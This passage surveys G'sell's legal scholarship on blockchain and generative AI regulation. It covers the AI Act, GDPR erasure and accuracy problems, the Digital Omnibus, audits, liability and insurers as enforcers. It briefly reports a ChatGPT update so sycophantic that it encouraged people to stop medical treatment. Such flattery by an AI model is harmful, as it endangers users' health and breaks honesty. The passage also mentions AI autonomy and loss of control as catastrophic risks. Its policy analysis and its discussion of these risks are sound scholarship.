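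The two sides are close on policy. De Filippi and colleagues still want states to regulate, but by using legal pressure to influence the norms of blockchain communities instead of making network operators enforce the law through code. G'sell also wants regulators to accept that the technology will always resist control. They disagree mostly about what a state's failure to stop a program proves. De Filippi and colleagues see it as a sign of a competing order, while G'sell thinks it shows that the law's reach is incomplete, as it is for many activities that nobody would call a legal order. She returned to the subject in a talk at Stanford in May 2026, *Rethinking the "Alegality" of Blockchain*.

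*We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* (2026), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, is much blunter. It calls the idea that code is law a fallacy and complains that litigants now use it as a defence, arguing that anything a protocol permits is lawful. That argument is clearly wrong, since an unlocked door permits entry without making burglary legal. But De Filippi and colleagues need only the weaker claim that the state cannot stop the code from running, which was true of the pools.

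It also matters what people use the code for. In the abstract of *Regulation by Blockchain* (2019), quoted by The Living Library, the legal scholar Karen Yeung described several relationships between blockchain code and the law. One is a game of "cat and mouse", and another, where people want to avoid slow and costly legal procedures, is "uneasy coexistence and mutual suspicion". The Lazarus Group was plainly playing cat and mouse, while Almeida only wanted to keep a gift private. An exchange can see that coins came out of a Tornado Cash pool, but not who put them in. If regulators told exchanges to refuse all such coins, they would hinder both the hackers and Almeida.

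## Work on the regulation of AI

Regulators of generative AI, unlike those of blockchain, usually know which companies to deal with, but they do not know what the next models will be able to do or how people will use them. G'sell has discussed this problem in a long comparative report (2024), an article on data protection (2025) and an interview published in English in June 2026. Over those two years, she became more doubtful about statutes and more interested in liability and insurance.

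### The options in 2024

In September 2024, G'sell revised *Regulating Under Uncertainty*, the 460-page report that grew out of the Stanford practicum. She intended it as a reference work for policymakers, industry, experts and students, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*.

The report for the Stanford Cyber Policy Center compares three approaches. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules. They know the technology best, can change the rules quickly and bear the cost of enforcement. But they also compete for market share, and without an independent authority nobody can be sure that they keep their promises.

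Under co-regulation, companies and public authorities work out the rules together. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The act sets the duties, and companies, officials, academics and civil society groups draft codes of practice that spell them out. A company can follow a code to show that it complies with the act. The main danger is that companies, which know more than the officials, will shape the standards in their own favor.

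Traditional regulation is binding, and an agency can force companies to disclose what they would prefer to hide. But legislators lack expertise, much of which is in industry. In 2023, industry produced 51 notable machine-learning models, compared with 15 from universities. Strict rules can also help the largest companies, because smaller ones cannot afford to comply.

G'sell placed countries on a scale from self-regulation to command and control. The United States was near the self-regulation end. The Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments from the leading AI companies in 2023, an approach she called "encouraged self-regulation". China was at the other end, with laws that made companies identify their users, monitor them and register any tool that could influence public opinion, and she put the EU in the middle. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring,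 and imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, such as those in education and employment. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but the Act sets no specific rules for spam filters. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever people use the models for.

The scale is useful, but it combines how strict the rules are with how governments make them. In her interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell described China's system, apart from surveillance, as quite flexible, with non-binding guidelines and a lot of dialogue between companies and the regulator. That sounds like co-regulation, though companies there can hardly refuse.

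Because nobody can predict all the uses of a general-purpose model, G'sell thought it particularly important to regulate the technology itself as well as its applications. She argued that both developers and outsiders should test models before release. She also thought enforcement would matter at least as much as legislation, and that governments would have to hire experts who are scarce and expensive. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, might prevent a few companies from dominating the market, but neither the developer nor the government can do much about misuse after release. She wanted governments to weigh these benefits and risks but did not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

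She was firmer about timing, writing that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information". The Indian magazine Down To Earth took this as the report's message in *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*. At a panel on the report in October 2024, G'sell cited a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot, though she acknowledged that some details were unclear. According to The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024), Janel Thamkul, a lawyer at the AI company Anthropic, warned against excessive caution. Gerard de Graaf, the EU's digital envoy, replied in effect that predictable rules help business by building consumer trust.

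Much of the map is now out of date. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration later used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A government that rejects AI legislation but can still restrict particular models is hard to place on G'sell's scale. South Korea has since adopted the AI law that its parliament was considering in 2024. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's deadlines, and the delay took effect in July 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

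### Can rules handle uncertainty?

Three days after the panel, Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A regulator can manage a risk because it knows roughly what might go wrong. Howell argued that with generative AI, complex systems interact with complex societies and some outcomes are impossible to know in advance, so rules based on risk management cannot prevent the harms that result.

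Howell preferred rules for specific uses of AI, along with ways to compensate people after harm occurs. Pearson, in *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, quotes her suggestion of an insurance fund, possibly international, for the inevitable harms. It would resemble ONIAM, the French fund for medical accidents.

Howell's argument works well against the AI Act's risk categories, which depend on the uses a provider intends, but less well against testing and transparency, because these are ways of finding out what might go wrong. A compensation fund would also be little help after a catastrophe, and G'sell argued for acting early partly because of such dangers. But G'sell's own later work moved toward redress, the approach Howell had preferred.

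### One request for erasure

The Stanford report had mentioned in passing that the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, seemed ill-suited to generative AI. G'sell developed the point in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (2025), an article about laws that go out of date soon after adoption.

Suppose a parent reads a chatbot's false claim that a teacher has a criminal record. The teacher learns that the chatbot's company trained its model on web text, including an old newspaper article about her, and asks the company to erase her data.

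The teacher might first ask what right the company had to use the article. The GDPR requires a legal basis. One possibility is consent, but the company could not have asked the millions of people whose data it collected. Consent must also be for a specific purpose, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of purposes. The other plausible basis is the company's "legitimate interest". In 2023 the EU's highest court refused to let Meta rely on this for tracking users to target advertising, which raised doubts about AI training too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, accepted it for AI on three conditions. The company must have a legitimate aim, it must need the data to achieve it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. The teacher cannot easily predict how an authority would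 apply this test to her case.

Next, she could complain that the answer was inaccurate. Companies must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, but the model may contain no false sentence about her to correct, because the chatbot composes each answer from probabilities. When a man complained that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong, OpenAI replied that the only effective solution was to block all personal data about him. It argued that this would unjustifiably restrict freedom of expression because he was a public figure.

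G'sell concluded that compliance with the accuracy rule "appears unattainable". This slightly overstates the difficulty, since the law requires only reasonable steps. The company could block answers about the teacher with much less damage to public debate than if she were a public figure. The European Data Protection Board has also said that providers must explain how unreliable the answers are, but a general warning would do little to protect her reputation.

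The company can delete the newspaper article from its files, but it has already trained the model on it. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a trained model does not contain personal data, because its internal numbers do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people. On this view, the teacher can object to what the chatbot writes about her, but the model contains no personal data to erase.

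The EDPB disagreed that December. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the risk is negligible both that someone could extract the data and that the model would reveal it in an answer. If a prompt can make the chatbot reproduce the article about the teacher, the model is not anonymous.

The EDPB has the better argument because, as G'sell pointed out, models sometimes memorize and repeat parts of their training data. A recognizable digital portrait is not anonymous, even though it is also a set of numbers that mean nothing individually. The drawback of the EDPB's approach is that it requires assessing each model separately.

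Even if the teacher wins, the company may not be able to do what she wants. It could train a new model without her data, which would be very expensive for one request, or try "machine unlearning", a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Either way, it would first have to find all the data about her, which is hard in a huge dataset. G'sell was unsure whether either method would satisfy the GDPR.

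National authorities have meanwhile acted independently. The Italian authority has temporarily restricted ChatGPT, ordered the suspension of the companion chatbot Replika and blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

G'sell concluded that more concrete and adaptable standards may have to replace broad laws based on general principles. She thought the AI Act somewhat better designed, because a panel of independent scientists and a forum of companies, academics and civil society groups advise its enforcers. She also asked whether soft law or self-regulation might suit very complex technologies better, but left the question open.

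Her example does not entirely support the lesson. "Legitimate interest" is a very broad principle, which is why the EDPB could stretch it to cover AI training. The right to erasure is harder to adapt because it is more concrete. G'sell opened the article with the French Civil Code of 1804, which industrialization gradually made outdated. But the code is still in force, largely because judges found new meanings in its general provisions, including those on liability that she studied early in her career. Broad principles can last a long time if courts have time to interpret them, and her better point is that AI may change too quickly for that.

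### The EU changes course

In September 2025, G'sell thought substantive reform of the GDPR was unlikely in the near future. Two months later, the European Commission proposed such a reform in its "Digital Omnibus", which would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws to reduce the cost of compliance (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The EU's member states agreed their position on the data protection part on October 21, 2026. According to Cornelißen, they want a new article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. Many companies already do this, but its legality is disputed. The privacy group noyb says in its statement *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

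The reform is not law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. G'sell was wrong about how soon reform would reach the agenda, but the GDPR's rules on AI training have not changed so far.

The new article would help the company in the teacher's case with the legal basis, but it would not make the chatbot accurate or remove anything from the model. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data. The dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB would probably continue.

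In the interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell worried that the EU was "backtracking" on its laws, and named both the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules and the reform of the GDPR. The English version is dated June 3, 2026, but the conversation probably took place around the end of 2025, because she described Trump's executive order against state AI laws, which he signed that December, as newly issued.

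G'sell has argued that the AI Act is unworkable, but she regretted its reform. She explained that the EU sends a contradictory signal when it adopts ambitious laws and then retreats for fear of Trump. Companies can plan around an imperfect law more easily than around one that may change before it applies. She also values having a single European law, however imperfect, because the alternative is 27 national ones. When people in Silicon Valley complain about the AI Act, she points to the hundreds of AI laws that American states have passed.

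This reconciles her views on the AI Act, which has expert bodies to keep it up to date and which the EU delayed before much of it had applied. It fits her views on the GDPR less well. If parts of that law do not suit AI, the EU has to amend them, and a clear legal basis for training would remove one of the uncertainties she complained about. Her objection makes most sense as a criticism of the EU's motives and timing.

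She had also become less optimistic about the AI Act's influence abroad. The Stanford report suggested that the act might set an international standard, as the GDPR had. In the interview, she said that the AI Act would not have this "Brussels effect", given Trump's campaign against European regulation.

### Catastrophic risk, audits and liability

G'sell told Renaissance Numérique that the chapter on risks had been the hardest part of the Stanford report to write. She distanced herself from both "accelerationists", who want no regulation, and "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity. She thought the doomers' scenario was too close to futurism, but she took other catastrophic risks more seriously, such as AI control of weapons or energy supplies falling into the wrong hands. She also found recent tests on biological weapons "somewhat concerning" because AI might help people without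 advanced skills.

But she also counted AI becoming "truly autonomous" among the catastrophic risks, which is much of what the doomers worry about, so the line between the two groups is less clear than she suggested. The Stanford report had been more neutral. It noted that experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, and gave existential risk as one reason for governments not to wait.

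G'sell is most frightened that millions of people confide in chatbots run by a few companies that are hard to hold to account. Someone could use what the companies know to influence how people vote. She also noticed that China, unlike the United States, has explicit rules on minimizing addiction to AI, especially among children.

G'sell wants independent auditors to examine AI systems before release. Her example was an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that it encouraged people to stop medical treatment. An audit might well have caught this, because the sycophancy was a general tendency that testers could look for. It would be less likely to catch a failure that appears only after months of conversation with one vulnerable person.

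Where the law does not require checks in advance, as in the United States, G'sell wants companies to face liability afterwards. She cited seven complaints against OpenAI in California over young people who had killed themselves after talking to ChatGPT. She said it is difficult to call a chatbot's answer "defective" because the answer depends on what the user typed. She wants courts to look at how the company developed, tested and released the system.

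French courts treat doctors in a similar way. A bad result does not prove negligence, and judges ask what the doctor did. Both approaches share a weakness, which here is that the families would still have to show that better testing would have prevented the deaths, a causal question of the kind G'sell focused on early in her career. Audits could help with this too, by leaving a record of what the company knew.

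In a February 2026 talk, described in MIT's *AI4 Society Seminar* (2026), G'sell argued that lawmakers should design AI liability with insurability in mind, as well as deterrence and compensation. She gave the talk partly because the EU had abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, though the EU still has a new directive on defective products, which covers software and makes producers strictly liable. Geistfeld (2026) also considers insurability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. He objects that many tort scholars neglect what insurers can cover when they favor strict liability for companies that sell AI on the grounds that it is too opaque for victims to prove negligence.

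### Insurers as enforcers

G'sell expects insurers to impose requirements on AI companies even where legislators disagree. If an insurer refuses to cover a model without an independent audit, she told Renaissance Numérique, the company has to get one, even if the law doesn't require it. She was thinking mainly of smaller companies that build on other companies' models, because the largest developers are rich enough to do without conventional insurance. She stressed that this research was at an early stage.

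One precedent dates from 1896, when American fire insurers founded the body that writes many of the country's fire safety codes, according to CSIS. A few insurers are starting to do something similar with AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before covering them.

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90 percent saw a need for AI coverage, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

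Most insurers, however, are moving toward excluding AI. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude it from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". An insurer that excludes AI altogether does not give a company the reason to be careful that a required audit would. The company can then either avoid AI or use it uninsured.

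Insurers have little data on past losses and cannot easily see which models a customer uses or how well it controls them. A fault in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer cannot rely on gains on some customers to cover losses on others.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that many existing policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and that explicit coverage will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes. They found that insurers currently cover some losses explicitly, cover some only through policies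 that do not mention AI, and exclude others.

Growth in the insurance market would not by itself prove G'sell right, because her argument requires insurers to check their customers as well as charge them premiums. Cyber insurance is a mixed precedent. CSIS credits its underwriters with shaping companies' security practices, but also reports that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify those practices.

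Another problem is that insurers have the least influence over the largest developers, which build the most powerful models. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of coverage, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A smaller company can commission an audit of its own product, but it cannot make OpenAI allow inspection of its models.

The plan could work for smaller companies if insurers had audits they could trust. CSIS wants governments to license independent auditors and speed up work on the standards those auditors would apply. G'sell looked to insurers partly because American legislators were unwilling to impose rules in advance, but insurers may need some of those rules for the plan to work.
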